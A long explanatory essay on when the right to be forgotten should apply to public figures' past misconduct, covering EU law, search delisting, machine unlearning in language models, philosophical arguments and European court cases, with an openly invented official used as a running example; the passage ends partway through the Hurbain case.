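# When AI systems should forget or retain information about public figures' misconduct

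## What does it mean for a search engine or an AI model to forget someone?

The right to be forgotten is a legal claim that people can bring against whoever publishes or points to information about them, asking for the information to be removed or made harder to find. The claim is strongest in Europe. It took its present shape there on 13 May 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014).

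In January and March 1998, *La Vanguardia*, a newspaper widely read in Catalonia, printed two notices of a real-estate auction held to recover social security debts. The notices named Mario Costeja González, and twelve years later a Google search for his name still returned links to both pages in the newspaper's online archive. In March 2010 he complained to the Spanish data protection agency, arguing that the proceedings had ended years earlier and that any mention of them was now irrelevant. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages, or to shield them from search engines, and he wanted Google to stop showing them.

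The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper because the labour ministry had ordered the notices published to attract as many bidders as possible, but it upheld the complaint against Google. Google sued, and Spain's National High Court sent the questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The CJEU sided with the agency. It held that a search company is a data controller, meaning a person or company that decides why and how personal data are processed, and so must answer requests about those data. This responsibility is separate from the publisher's. Someone who searches for a name gets "a structured overview" of what the internet holds about that person, and can build a profile that would otherwise take great effort to put together. The judges thought this could intrude on privacy more than the original publication did. They added that even true and lawfully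 published information can become "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" over time, and that the person need not show any harm. The notices were sixteen years old, and Google had to remove the links to them from the results for Costeja González's name unless the Spanish court found a special public interest in keeping them. The newspaper could leave the pages online.

The CJEU said that a person's rights generally outweigh both the search company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information through a search on the person's name. But the balance can tip the other way, for example when the person plays a role in public life. Costeja González was an easy case, involving an old private debt and a man with no significant public role. It did not involve a politician or wrongdoing, and the judges did not say how large a public role must be to tip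 the balance, so later courts have had to work that out.

The EU then wrote the right into Article 17 of its *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Under Article 17 a controller must erase a person's data "without undue delay" if any one of six grounds applies:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose behind their collection;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
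- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires the erasure;
- the data come from an online service offered to a child.

The duty to erase does not apply to the extent that processing is necessary for one of five purposes. For reports of misconduct, the most important is "exercising the right of freedom of expression and information". The others are legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The words "to the extent that" mean the exemption can apply in part, so a search company might need to keep a page findable in general but not need to show it in searches for a person's name.

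The GDPR also moved the burden of proof. Under the older directive that governed *Google Spain*, a person who objected had to show compelling grounds. Now the search company has to show them, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, explained in its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). The company may refuse a request if it can demonstrate that showing the link is "strictly necessary" for internet users' freedom of information. In an example from the Board's factsheet *Search engine delisting* (2026), a search engine may refuse a high-ranking official's request to delist an article about a recent corruption scandal in their office. The exemption lifts the duty to erase but creates no duty to keep, so a search company that grants such requests too readily does not violate Article 17.

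People disagree about whether the same article binds the developer of an AI model, partly because it is hard to say where in a model the data would be.

### Four places for one report

Suppose that in 2009 a court convicted Edda Morvay, an invented deputy minister for ports, of taking bribes over a dredging contract, and a regional newspaper reported the verdict. Information from that report can now be in four places: the newspaper's page, a search engine's index, the weights of a language model trained on the page, and an answer that an AI assistant writes after fetching the page. Forgetting works differently in each place and is usually controlled by a different organization, and removing the information from one place does not remove it from the others.

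On the source page, the newspaper can delete the article or remove Morvay's name from it. Erasure, in the GDPR's sense, is the deletion of personal data by whoever holds them. Anonymisation here means removing only the name from the article. The joint factsheet *Right to be forgotten* (2025), from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), distinguishes both of these measures, which change an article's content, from those that only limit access to it.

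Limits on access work through the search engine's index, which is essentially a large table that maps words to the pages containing them. The newspaper can tell search engines not to index the page at all, which is called de-indexing. Or the search engine can stop showing the page in results for Morvay's name, which is called delisting and is the remedy Costeja González won. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

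| Measure | Who acts | Search for "Edda Morvay" | Search for "dredging bribery trial" | The article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | Search engine | Article missing | Article appears, with her name in it | Unchanged |
| De-indexing | Newspaper | Article missing | Article missing | Unchanged, for readers who have the link |
| Anonymisation | Newspaper | Article missing, unless her name survives somewhere such as the web address | Article appears without her name | Name gone |
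| Erasure of the article | Newspaper | Article missing | Article missing | Gone, though copies on other sites remain |

Delisting is the mildest form of forgetting. The EDPB says the data stay in the search engine's index and cache, as well as on the source site. Full erasure from the index is for exceptional cases, such as when a search engine ignored a publisher's instruction not to index a page.

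### Searching for a name and searching for an affair

Delisting applies only to searches for a person's name because the court objected to the profile that such searches produce. A page about the dredging affair does Morvay a particular harm when it appears for everyone who looks her up, such as a landlord or a new neighbour. Someone who searches for the affair is not looking for information about her in particular. Removing the page from results for her name prevents the harm the judges identified and leaves the history of the affair intact. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris, which after a successful request no longer appears for "john smith" but still appears for "trip to paris".

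If Morvay's request succeeded, a search for the dredging scandal would still bring up the article with her name in it, but this would help only people who already knew about the scandal. A voter who saw her name on a ballot for mayor and searched for it would not find the article. For a private person this seems a fair compromise. For a candidate it hides the conviction from the people who have the most use for it, which is the best reason for the court's exception for public life.

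The rule is less settled for searches that combine a person's name with other terms. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, wrote in its comments to the EDPB (2020) that courts in several countries had refused to extend delisting to such searches. Its members have an interest in a narrow rule. Google describes a wider practice, in which a delisted page disappears for queries "containing" the name. By that description, a search for "Edda Morvay dredging" would not return the article either.

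### Weights and retrieved answers

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Whatever the model can reproduce about Morvay is spread across those weights, so there is no entry for anyone to delete. Staufer (2025) explains in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a search engine's operator can delete its reference to an outside document, whereas a language model stores information implicitly, with no direct link back to its training data.

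It takes an experiment to find out whether a model has memorised a fact about someone. Staufer treats a personal fact as a person, a property and a value, such as Morvay, "convicted of", bribery. Using several wordings, he compares the probability the model assigns to the true sentence with the probabilities it assigns to the same sentence with false values. If the true value ranks first, he counts the association as learned. He tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that memorisation rose with the size of the model and with the person's presence on the web. Models have therefore probably memorised ministers' convictions more often than shopkeepers', which would mean they have memorised best the people with the weakest claim to be forgotten.

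Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Under the strict definition, unlearning succeeds if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on the same dataset without the data to be removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for this. Training a model to refuse or filtering its output may be useful, but it doesn't establish whether the data still influence the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also distinguishes removing data's influence from suppressing outputs, and warns that people who confuse the two will misjudge what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

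The strict definition allows a model to keep naming Morvay even after the developer has perfectly removed the influence of the newspaper's article. If forty other pages in the training data mention her conviction, a model trained without the article would still name her, so the altered model may too. To remove the fact itself, someone must decide what counts as part of it: the verdict, the dredging contract, the name of the deputy minister who replaced her. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about a request to "forget Stephen King", which could cover his life, his books, or discussion of the film adaptations. They regard such choices as matters of policy that no forget set can settle.

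With retrieval, the assistant fetches web pages or documents while it answers, so the text of the report need not be in the weights. Forgetting then means that the assistant does not fetch the page, or leaves its content out of the answer. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) studied a model built to look facts up in an external database and concluded that the database administrator, much more than the model, determines what is forgotten. The experiments used one small model and databases of a few hundred facts at most, so they are weak evidence about larger systems. They also showed that deleting a person's aliases is not enough, because other entries can express the same fact in different words.

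Search engines and language models are now built into each other, as Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) noted in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*. This blurs the distinction between searching for a name and searching for an event. A user asks an assistant about Edda Morvay. The assistant finds a harmless page that lists her as a former deputy minister for ports, then searches for scandals at the ports ministry and returns the dredging article. The software has turned the user's name query into an event query, which delisting does not cover. Even an assistant that doesn't search may still produce the conviction from its weights.

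### Public figures and kinds of misconduct

Article 17 does not define a public figure. The CJEU wrote only that the public's interest "may vary" with a person's role in public life, which makes it a matter of degree. Here, a public figure is someone who holds public office, or whose position or fame gives them influence over public matters. A head of government is a public figure in every respect, and a town councillor is one in her town. Google sorts requesters along similar lines, with one category for current and former officials and politicians, and another for people known internationally or prominent in one region or field, such as an academic well known to her colleagues. Most others count as private individuals. The ECtHR and FRA factsheet describes a man near the bottom of the scale, whose brother managed the office of an Austrian presidential candidate. That family connection did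 not justify a newspaper's running his photograph with the label "convicted neo-Nazi" two decades after his conviction.

Reports of misconduct differ as much in standing as the people do:

- A conviction is a criminal court's finding of guilt that still stands.
- A spent conviction is one that the law no longer requires the person to disclose, after a set time. The finding of guilt has not changed.
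- An official finding comes from a body other than a criminal court, such as an audit office or a parliamentary ethics committee.
- A dropped charge is an accusation that prosecutors brought and then abandoned, so that no court ruled on it.
- An acquittal is a court's decision, after a trial, not to convict.
- An allegation is a claim by a witness, a rival or a newspaper on which no official body has ruled.

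Google tends to favour delisting for spent convictions, acquittals and accusations that a court has found false, though it also weighs the age of the material and the nature of the crime. Its statistics group crimes, acquittals and exonerations under "professional wrongdoing", so readers cannot tell from the delisting rate for that category whether Google treated guilty people differently from those who were cleared.

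Several of these kinds can also apply to one person over time. Morvay faced an allegation in 2007, a charge in 2008 and a conviction in 2009, which may since have become spent, and each stage produced its own articles. Had the court acquitted her, the 2008 article about the charge would still be accurate about 2008, but a reader who found only that article would get the wrong idea of her.

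## Why let anyone's past wrongdoing fade, and why does power weaken the case?

A report of Edda Morvay's bribery conviction stays true over time, so anyone who wants to hide it from searches for her name has to explain why a true report should become harder to find.

In his influential book *Delete* (2009), the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that people used to forget by default because remembering took time, effort and money. Cheap storage and search engines have reversed this, so forgetting now takes effort. Blanchette, an information scholar who reviewed the book, describes two worries behind it. The first is that institutions that keep everything gain power over individuals, who start to censor themselves. The second is that people who always have a detailed past in front of them find it harder to generalise, and so to decide well in the present. Mayer-Schönberger proposed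 software that makes users choose an expiry date for every file they save.

His book and the writing since then contain at least three arguments for letting wrongdoing fade. They have different weak points, and power affects each one differently.

### Change, punishment and distortion

The simplest argument starts from the fact that people change:

1. People use what they know of someone's past to predict how that person will behave.
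2. Because people change, an old wrong tends to predict behaviour less well as the years pass.
3. A search for a name can bring up the old wrong as easily after twenty years as after one.
4. So searchers will give the wrong more weight than it deserves, unless someone makes it harder to find.

*Delete* opens with Stacy Snyder, a student teacher in Pennsylvania who was refused her teaching certificate because she had put a picture of herself, apparently drunk, on MySpace. Farrell (2009), in *Book of the week*, objected that anecdotes are poor evidence, and that digital records decay too, as links die and hard drives fail. Snyder's picture was also recent, so her case shows how widely a record can travel but little about how long it should last. Farrell thought the book's point about judgment was stronger. Someone who rereads an old angry email may become angry again, even after forgiving the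 sender, because the record restores an importance that memory had sensibly let fade.

The last step is the weak one. Searchers can see dates and could discount old news. Mayer-Schönberger thought that this would help, as would technology that showed every fact in its full context, but that neither was enough. Time alone is also poor evidence of reform. The person's later conduct is better evidence, but a searcher who never finds the old wrong has nothing to compare it with.

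A different argument concerns fairness to people who have already paid for what they did:

1. A court fixes a punishment in proportion to the offence, and the punishment ends.
2. Exposure under one's own name goes on costing a person work, housing and friends after that.
3. No court weighed those costs or set a limit to them.
4. So permanent exposure punishes people beyond their sentence.

Mayer-Schönberger (2018), in *Remembering (to) Delete*, gives the example of prison inmates' mug shots, which anyone can still find online long after the authorities have expunged the criminal records. The state has decided that the matter is over, and the search results undo that decision. One can object, rightly it seems, that a landlord who turns Morvay away is not punishing her, and that courts hold trials in public partly so that people will know the result. But the state attaches legal consequences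 to a conviction and then lifts them, so it has some reason to care whether lifting them has any effect. This argument applies only to people who have served a sentence, so it does not cover an official who resigned before prosecutors acted.

The philosopher Carnegy-Arbuthnott (2023), in *Privacy, Publicity, and the Right to Be Forgotten*, offers what is probably the best of the three arguments. It concerns the impression that search results give:

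1. Searchers reasonably take the top results for a name to be relevant to judging that person.
2. After enough time, it is no longer reasonable to make a person answer for certain true facts.
3. A prominent result about such a fact invites searchers to make the person answer for it anyway.
4. So the person has a claim against the way the fact is displayed, even though it is true and public.

She calls this a claim against distortion. It differs from a privacy claim, which concerns who may learn something, and from a defamation claim, which concerns falsehoods. It can be wrong to raise something even when everyone knows it. Her example is a first date. Most people now think it acceptable to look someone up beforehand, and perhaps to ask about what they found, but it would be gauche to mention having trawled through old newspaper archives. She borrows a second example from the philosopher Thomas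 Nagel, in which two academics meet at a party just after one has harshly criticized the other's book in a review. Both know about the review, but they make small talk.

This explains why, in *Google Spain*, Google had to drop the link while the newspaper kept the page, a result critics found incoherent. The legal scholar Robert Post argued that a link means nothing beyond the page it points to, so the court should have treated both alike. Carnegy-Arbuthnott replies that a search engine ranks results by relevance, and a high rank implies that the fact still matters.

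She raises a difficulty with her own argument. If everyone looks everyone up, asking about very old results may become normal, and the social norm she relies on will have disappeared. She answers that the law can help preserve norms that people have good reason to keep. She does not specify how long anyone must answer for a given wrong. She also does not think removal is always the right remedy, since a search engine could rank the result lower instead. Floridi, in *The Right to Be Forgotten* (2015), similarly regretted that the CJEU required removal when a search company could have ranked old pages lower or annotated them.

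### Forgetting and forgiving

Forgiving is different from forgetting, though people who defend second chances often speak of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* explains that someone who forgives still judges that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer had no good excuse. Someone who has forgotten the act makes no judgment about it. People also forgive for a reason, whereas forgetting "may just happen", as the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy puts it (quoted in Hieronymi 1999).

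Margalit (2004), in *The Ethics of Memory*, asks what people owe it to one another to remember, above all within the "thick" relations of family, friendship and nation. He compares two biblical images of forgiveness. In one, God blots out a sin as if it had never happened, and in the other, God covers it up, so that it remains but no longer counts against the sinner. Margalit prefers covering up as a model for people because nobody can forget at will, but a victim can decide to stop treating the wrong as a reason to act against the wrongdoer, and forgetting may follow later.

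Delisting is closer to covering up than to blotting out, because the page stays online. Floridi similarly defines closure as "remembering without recalling". He cites the prophet Isaiah, who told Israel not to dwell on the exodus but did not want Israel to forget it.

A search company that delists a page has not forgiven anyone. Many philosophers hold that only the victim can forgive, and others extend this to people closely connected to the victim or the wrong. In Morvay's case the victims are the firms that bid honestly for the dredging contract and the taxpayers who overpaid. Voters may still need to know about the verdict even if some of these victims forgive her, and her new neighbours may have no need to know even if none ever does. Her remorse therefore matters to a delisting request mainly as evidence that she has changed.

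### What the public needs the record for

Voters give an elected official power over them for years and cannot try her out first, so what she did in earlier posts is among the best evidence they have. Clients choosing a professional are in a similar position, but only some past conduct is relevant to their choice. ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights* (2023), a statement by a group that campaigns for free expression, describes a Belgian doctor whose conviction for a fatal road accident in 1994 was still easy for his patients to find online. Patients can learn little from the accident about how well he treats them, but they could learn a great deal from a conviction for defrauding patients. The argument from choice therefore supports keeping information only when it is relevant to the job.

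Lasting exposure may also deter abuse of office. An official considering a bribe has more to lose if the story will follow her for life than if the law clears her name after ten years. How much this adds is uncertain, because most of the loss (the post, the income, perhaps liberty) comes early. Exposure can also deter things the public wants. Farrell observed in 2009 that American politicians had learned not to say anything even slightly controversial where someone might record it, and political talk had become blander. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that the deterrence argument is stronger for bribes than for clumsy remarks.

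Victims also have a claim to be heard. Margalit devotes a chapter to the moral witness, someone who has suffered from an evil and testifies in the hope that somebody will listen. His examples come from atrocities, which are very different from a dredging bribe. But suppose a court convicted an official of assaulting an employee. If a search engine delists the report for the official's name, the victim's account disappears from where his next employee would look. The victim did not agree to this, and under Article 17 the request is between the official and the search company. The claim to be heard belongs to the victim, though, and some victims would rather nobody found the story.

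Finally, historians and journalists need sources. ARTICLE 19 compares changes to newspaper archives to rewriting history, and cites the news site PrimaDaNoi to show the harm such demands can do. After Italian courts ordered the site to delete a two-year-old article, it received a series of similar requests, including 240 legal demands, 40 of which went to court. The cost of litigation forced it to close. This is evidence against making publishers alter their pages, though weaker evidence against delisting. Floridi thinks that delisting does not obstruct investigative journalism, which "is not really about googling a name". But he also warns that when people reach information mainly through links, a page without links becomes unavailable in practice. Both points can be true, because ordinary voters, unlike reporters, usually don't know where to look.

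### How power changes the arguments

The argument from change depends on evidence about character, and power affects that evidence. Suppose Morvay left politics after her conviction and has run a garden centre without trouble since. A landlord can learn most of what he needs to know from that record, but voters can learn much less, because nobody had a reason to bribe her in those years. Power also changes who is harmed by a mistake. A landlord who wrongly distrusts Morvay harms her, while voters who wrongly trust her with office harm the whole town.

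The argument from punishment weakens for a different reason. Someone who cannot rent a flat has lost something that everyone needs, but nobody has a right to be elected. Voters who reject Morvay because of the verdict are refusing her a job that would let her repeat the offence, not adding to her sentence.

Carnegy-Arbuthnott argues that what it is reasonable to ask depends on the setting, so her argument accounts for power without a special exception. Bringing up the 2009 verdict on a date with Morvay would be rude, but a journalist who failed to bring it up at a campaign meeting would be doing a poor job. Carnegy-Arbuthnott also argues that everyone else should have some protection because people with money can already hire firms to push unwelcome results down the page. That fact weighs against protecting the rich and powerful, since a legal claim would add to the means of concealment they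 already have. Mayer-Schönberger's worry about institutions that know too much about individuals also applies less when the individual runs the institution.

Mayer-Schönberger's argument for forgetting easily goes wrong when it is applied to people in power. As Floridi puts it, "Old news is not synonymous with irrelevant news." Among the people whom memory has harmed, Mayer-Schönberger lists a German minister of higher education who had to resign over "relatively minor transgressions decades ago". This was Annette Schavan, who stepped down in 2013 after the University of Düsseldorf found plagiarism in her 1980 thesis and withdrew her doctorate. She denied the plagiarism. If she had been running a shop by then, a finding about a thesis more than thirty years old would have mattered to hardly anyone. But she was the minister responsible for research, and a university had officially found that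 her own research was dishonest.

Some claims survive even in high office. Carnegy-Arbuthnott limits claims against distortion to matters for which it was once right to hold the person accountable. An illness or a parent's crime was never such a matter. Nobody ever had to answer for it, and winning an election does not create a duty to start. Privacy protects these facts, and power weakens that protection only where the fact affects how the person does the job:

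- Health: Morvay's treatment for alcoholism in 1995 is her own business. If she later signed contracts while drunk, the public has a claim to know what she did in office, and this still need not include her medical history.
- Family: a conviction of Morvay's son belongs to his past, and he can make his own request. It becomes part of her record if she used her position to get the charges dropped.
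- Childhood: a theft at fourteen was a wrong for which she did have to answer, so it differs from an illness. But the argument from change is at its strongest here, and she held no power at the time. Blanchette mentions the sealing of juvenile criminal records as a form of forgetting that already exists. A grave crime at seventeen is a harder case.

How a particular wrong relates to the particular power a person holds seems to matter more than whether they are a public figure, though this is hard to turn into a workable rule. A simpler rule would take the right to be forgotten away from public figures and leave it to everybody else, which Floridi calls a disappointing solution that "merely doubles the difficulties". Private people sometimes do things that the public needs to know about, and it is hard to say who counts as a public figure when people move in and out of public life.

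### Can a public figure become private again?

If power weakens the claim to be forgotten, losing power might restore it. In *Becoming private after public allegations*, the legal scholar Gajda (2026) defends a version of this idea for the United States, where courts give speech strong protection. In 2018, a woman unknown to the public alleged that a Supreme Court nominee had assaulted her when both were in high school. He denied it. The allegation made her a public figure, culturally and legally. Gajda argues that enough time can undo this status, citing case law, legal scholarship and newsroom practice. But she concludes that this woman cannot return to private life anytime soon. Even if the woman had become private again, events "of her own design" in 2024 made her a public figure once more.

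Gajda writes about an accuser, and the argument does not carry over unchanged to a wrongdoer. The woman held no office and became famous for a single act of speaking out. The public would also lose little if she returned to private life, since a search engine could stop showing the story for her name and still show it for the name of the man she accused. Morvay wants to protect the same name that voters would search. Her status can fade while the public's interest in what she did as deputy minister continues, because the contract, the money and the verdict are part of how the ports ministry worked.

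Still, the basic idea seems sound for a former official who has left public life. After Morvay has spent fifteen years at the garden centre, most people who look her up are customers and neighbours, and the arguments from punishment and distortion have recovered much of their strength. If she then runs for mayor, the reasons for showing the verdict return. Floridi noted that information can lose its public interest and later regain it, so delisting ought to be equally changeable. He thought the result, if feasible at all, would be "rather chaotic".

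A rule that waits for new public acts before restoring a verdict to search results works only if somebody notices those acts. A candidacy is public, but a search company that granted a request years ago may have no reason to check who is running. Morvay might also have less visible influence, by advising a shipping company on its dealings with her old ministry or raising money for a party, without ever appearing on a ballot. Party members deciding whether to nominate her would search for her name before she became a candidate. The verdict would be most useful to them then, but it would still be hidden.

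### The right to be remembered

Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025), in *The Right to Be Remembered*, go further than the other defenders of retention. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People increasingly learn about the past from language models, which give a single fluent answer where a search engine gives a list of sources.
2. A few companies choose the training data, set the filters and shape the answers through further training.
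3. Users rarely notice what an answer leaves out.
4. So the choices of a few companies can become gaps in public memory, and the shared interest in a complete record should generally outweigh individual claims to erasure.

They call collective memory a public good, partly because it preserves evidence of wrongdoing, and they compare removing data from a trained model to a lobotomy.

The first three steps are plausible, but they are not enough to support the conclusion. Zhavoronkov and colleagues' evidence concerns information lost through neglect, not erasure requests. They report that some analyses find the median web address stops working after about ten years, and that only about 40 percent of 496,665 biomedical articles from 1966 to 2015 had the standard digital identifier that helps people find them. They worry most about people with little presence online, such as researchers who publish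 in less dominant languages. Staufer's experiments suggest that ministers are in the opposite position. Zhavoronkov and colleagues also say that remembrance does not mean "the perpetuation of all data", which leaves room for a shopkeeper to ask that an assistant stop mentioning his spent conviction.

The strongest reply is that their worry about corporate power is a reason to allow erasure. Carnegy-Arbuthnott argues that giving individuals control over their public profiles is one way to keep power from concentrating in a few large corporations. She was writing about search engines, but the point seems to apply to AI developers too. If the danger is that a few companies decide what everyone remembers, a rule that lets those companies refuse nearly every request leaves the decision with them. A claim to erasure is one of the few ways a person outside the company can contest what it does.

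This reply is good against a general priority for remembering, but much weaker when the person asking is powerful. A shopkeeper's request limits the company's power over him, while a minister's may only let two powerful parties decide between them what the public can find. Erasure claims could also strengthen the companies if they are the ones who judge the requests. Floridi complained that the CJEU had made search companies into gatekeepers with even more say over what people can find. He wanted people to go to the publisher first, and publishers to be told of every delisting request and have a right of appeal. In a dispute over Morvay's verdict, the newspaper that reported the trial could then object, and it has more reason than the search company to argue for keeping the story in view.

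## How have courts decided when a known person asks to be forgotten?

If Edda Morvay wanted a court to hide the report of her conviction, she could sue the search company that lists it or the newspaper that published it. Judges have treated these two claims very differently. Since *Google Spain*, they have mostly weighed a list of factors in each case to decide how large a public role must be to defeat a request. Few of the claimants held high office. They include a politician caught up in a party-funding investigation, a mayor's former aide, two men convicted of murdering an actor, and two businessmen with criminal records.

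### Four French requests to Google

The EU's main ruling on such requests is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GC, AF, BH, ED v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), which lawyers call *GC and Others*. Four people had asked Google to delist pages about them:

- GC had been head of cabinet to a mayor and a candidate in local elections. During the 2011 campaign, someone using a pseudonym posted a satirical photomontage on YouTube that referred to an intimate relationship between her and the mayor, and to its effect on her career. By the time Google refused her request, she had left the mayor's office and was neither a councillor nor a candidate.
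- AF had been a public relations officer for the Church of Scientology. A 2008 article in the newspaper *Libération* about the suicide of a church member mentioned him in that role and described his comments to the reporter. He had since left the job.
- BH, a politician, had faced questioning in an investigation, opened in 1995, into the funding of the Parti républicain. The proceedings against him ended in 2010 with an order discharging him, but most of the links led to articles from the start of the investigation, which did not mention the outcome.
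- ED had received a seven-year prison sentence for sexual assaults on children under 15. Two newspapers had reported the hearing, one of them with intimate details about him.

Google refused all four requests, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, closed the requesters' complaints. The requesters then went to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU what EU law required.

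EU law sets tighter limits on the use of some kinds of data, including data on political opinions, religious beliefs, health, sex life and criminal offences. The CJEU rejected Google's argument that the nature of its work should exempt it from these limits, but held that they bind a search company only once someone makes a request. It also held that data about an investigation or trial count as criminal data even if no one proved the offence. BH, whose case ended in a discharge, therefore started with the same protection as ED, who was convicted.

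Under the CJEU's test, a search company that receives a request about a page with such data may keep it in the results for the person's name only if searchers' freedom of information makes this "strictly necessary", the standard that the EDPB's guidelines also use. If the person has plainly made the data public, the company can usually refuse. For reports of an earlier stage of criminal proceedings that no longer match the current situation, the judges told search companies to consider all the circumstances, in particular:

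- what the offence was and how serious it was;
- how far the proceedings went and how they ended;
- how much time has passed;
- the person's part in public life;
- how the person has behaved in the past;
- how much interest the public has in the matter when the request arrives;
- what the page contains and how it presents it;
- how the publication affects the person.

The judges did not rank these eight factors, one of which is the person's role in public life. A search company therefore has to decide for itself how to weigh someone's career as a minister against the passage of twenty years.

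The judges were more definite about links that a search company keeps. No later than when the person makes the request, the company must reorder the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, with pages reporting that position first. So even if Google could keep the 1995 articles about BH, a search for his name would have to list pages reporting his discharge above them.

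This duty is a good remedy for politicians because it corrects a misleading impression without hiding anything from voters. But it works only if somebody has published a page about the outcome, and the press often covers the start of an investigation more fully than its end. It can also hurt the person who asks. If Morvay wanted Google to delist the 2008 articles about her charge and Google refused, it would have to put a page about her 2009 conviction at the top of the list. The judges did not say whether the current legal position changes again when a conviction becomes spent.

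They also did not say whether GC or BH should win, because in such a reference the CJEU explains EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court. In December 2019 the Conseil d'État issued thirteen judgments that turned the CJEU's answers into general rules. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), Google could refuse to delist sensitive or criminal data only if access through a search for the person's name was strictly necessary to inform the public. For other data about private life, an overriding public interest was enough. The Conseil d'État also decides each case on the circumstances at the date of its ruling, so a claimant strengthens her case by leaving politics while it is pending and weakens it by announcing a candidacy.

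### The regulators' checklists

Regulators have set out longer lists of factors than judges have. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), published thirteen questions for handling complaints about delisting, none of which settles a case alone. The questions include whether the person is a minor, whether the data are accurate and up to date, whether the data concern the person's working life, whether the person chose to make the data public, and whether the data put the person at risk.

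The Working Party treated "a role in public life" as a broader category than "public figure". It said politicians, senior officials, business people and members of the regulated professions can usually be considered to have such a role. It expected regulators to favour delisting for minor offences from long ago and to be less willing for serious, recent ones. This leaves out the two most difficult combinations, a serious old offence and a minor recent one.

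The EDPB's Guidelines 5/2019 kept these criteria in use for objections under the GDPR. Among the points they count in favour of delisting are:

- the person plays no role in public life;
- the information affects the person's privacy and is unrelated to their professional life;
- a court has found that it amounts to libel, hate speech or a similar offence against the person;
- it looks like verified fact but is inaccurate;
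- it concerns a relatively minor offence that happened a long time ago, and it causes the person harm.

Morvay's conviction for taking bribes meets none of these conditions while she seeks office. A sitting minister's fine from thirty years ago for a scuffle outside a bar would meet some and fail others, and the criteria include no rule for deciding which should prevail.

### Two English businessmen

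In *NT1 and NT2 v Google* (2018), the High Court of England and Wales used the Working Party's criteria to decide the claims of two anonymized men. Each had run a controversial business and had a conspiracy conviction that was now legally spent.

NT1's conviction dated from the late 1990s and arose from his property business. His prison sentence was too long for the conviction to become spent until Parliament changed the law with effect from 2014. NT2's conviction dated from the early 2000s. He had hired investigators who used phone tapping and computer hacking to find out who was acting against his company, and he spent six weeks in custody.

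The CJEU had said that a person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding a page by searching for that person's name. The English judge instead started by treating privacy and freedom of expression as equal in rank. He said an offender's privacy rights generally begin to apply at rehabilitation, when the conviction becomes spent. From then on, the spent status carries some weight, but a court must still balance it against freedom of expression and information.

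NT1 lost. The judge thought the conviction concerned his business life rather than his private life, and that press reports of a trial are a foreseeable result of committing a crime. NT1 had also misled people after leaving prison, and he did not accept his guilt or show remorse. Since he was still in business, the old reports helped people who might deal with him judge his honesty.

NT2 won, and Google had to delist the links. He had acknowledged his guilt, and his current business was in a quite different field. The judge found that the old offence had little if any relevance to anyone who might do business with him now.

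NT1's conviction was the older of the two, so the passage of time cannot explain the different outcomes. The most important factor was whether people still needed to know about the offence before trusting the man, which is close to what the moral arguments recommend. The weight the court gave to remorse is more troubling. An offender who keeps denying a fraud may well deceive customers again, but a wrongly convicted person would deny it too.

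### When the claim is against a newspaper

Claims against publishers have reached the ECtHR, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law. Article 8 protects private life, including reputation, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The court asks whether the national courts weighed the two rights properly, rather than deciding the dispute afresh, and needs strong reasons to overrule a court that did. As a result, it has approved opposite outcomes in different countries.

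*M.L. and W.W. v. Germany* (2018) was a claim by two men whom a German court had convicted in 1993 of murdering a well-known actor. Around the time of their release, in 2007 and 2008, they asked several media organisations to remove their full names from old reports in online archives. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused, and the ECtHR found that the refusal did not violate their right to private life. It gave five main reasons:

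- the reports still contributed to a debate of public interest when the men made their requests;
- the men were not simply private individuals unknown to the public;
- after their conviction they had approached the press themselves, in an effort to have the proceedings reopened;
- the reports were objective and did not set out to disparage them;
- access to the reports was limited, since some were behind a paywall or open only to subscribers.

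The men were known only because of the murder and the publicity around the trial. On this reasoning, a notorious criminal has a weaker claim to be forgotten than an obscure one who did the same thing. That is defensible where the crime became part of public history, but it also makes the claim depend on which crimes newspapers chose to cover. The point about approaching the press is harder to accept, since people who think they were wrongly convicted have few other ways to gain support.

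The ECtHR had already ruled similarly on allegations. In *Fuchsmann v. Germany* (2017), an international businessman had asked German courts to ban statements in a *New York Times* article that accused him of involvement in gold smuggling and embezzlement, and of links to Russian organised crime. The ECtHR accepted the German courts' refusal, partly because the article had a sufficient factual basis and mainly concerned his professional life. In a Polish case from 2013, it even let a newspaper keep an article online after national courts had found it to be poorly founded. The article alleged that two lawyers had grown rich by helping politicians in dubious deals. The judges thought courts should not remove all traces of such an article, and noted that one of the lawyers could have asked for a note about the rulings in his favour.

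### The Belgian doctor

*Hurbain* had the opposite outcome. In 1994 *Le Soir*, a leading Belgian daily, printed about twenty lines on several fatal road accidents. The article named G., a doctor who had caused one of them while under the influence of alcohol, killing two people and injuring three. In 2000 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence, and in 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, which removed the conviction from his criminal record. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online for free. By 2012 the article was the first Google result for his name.

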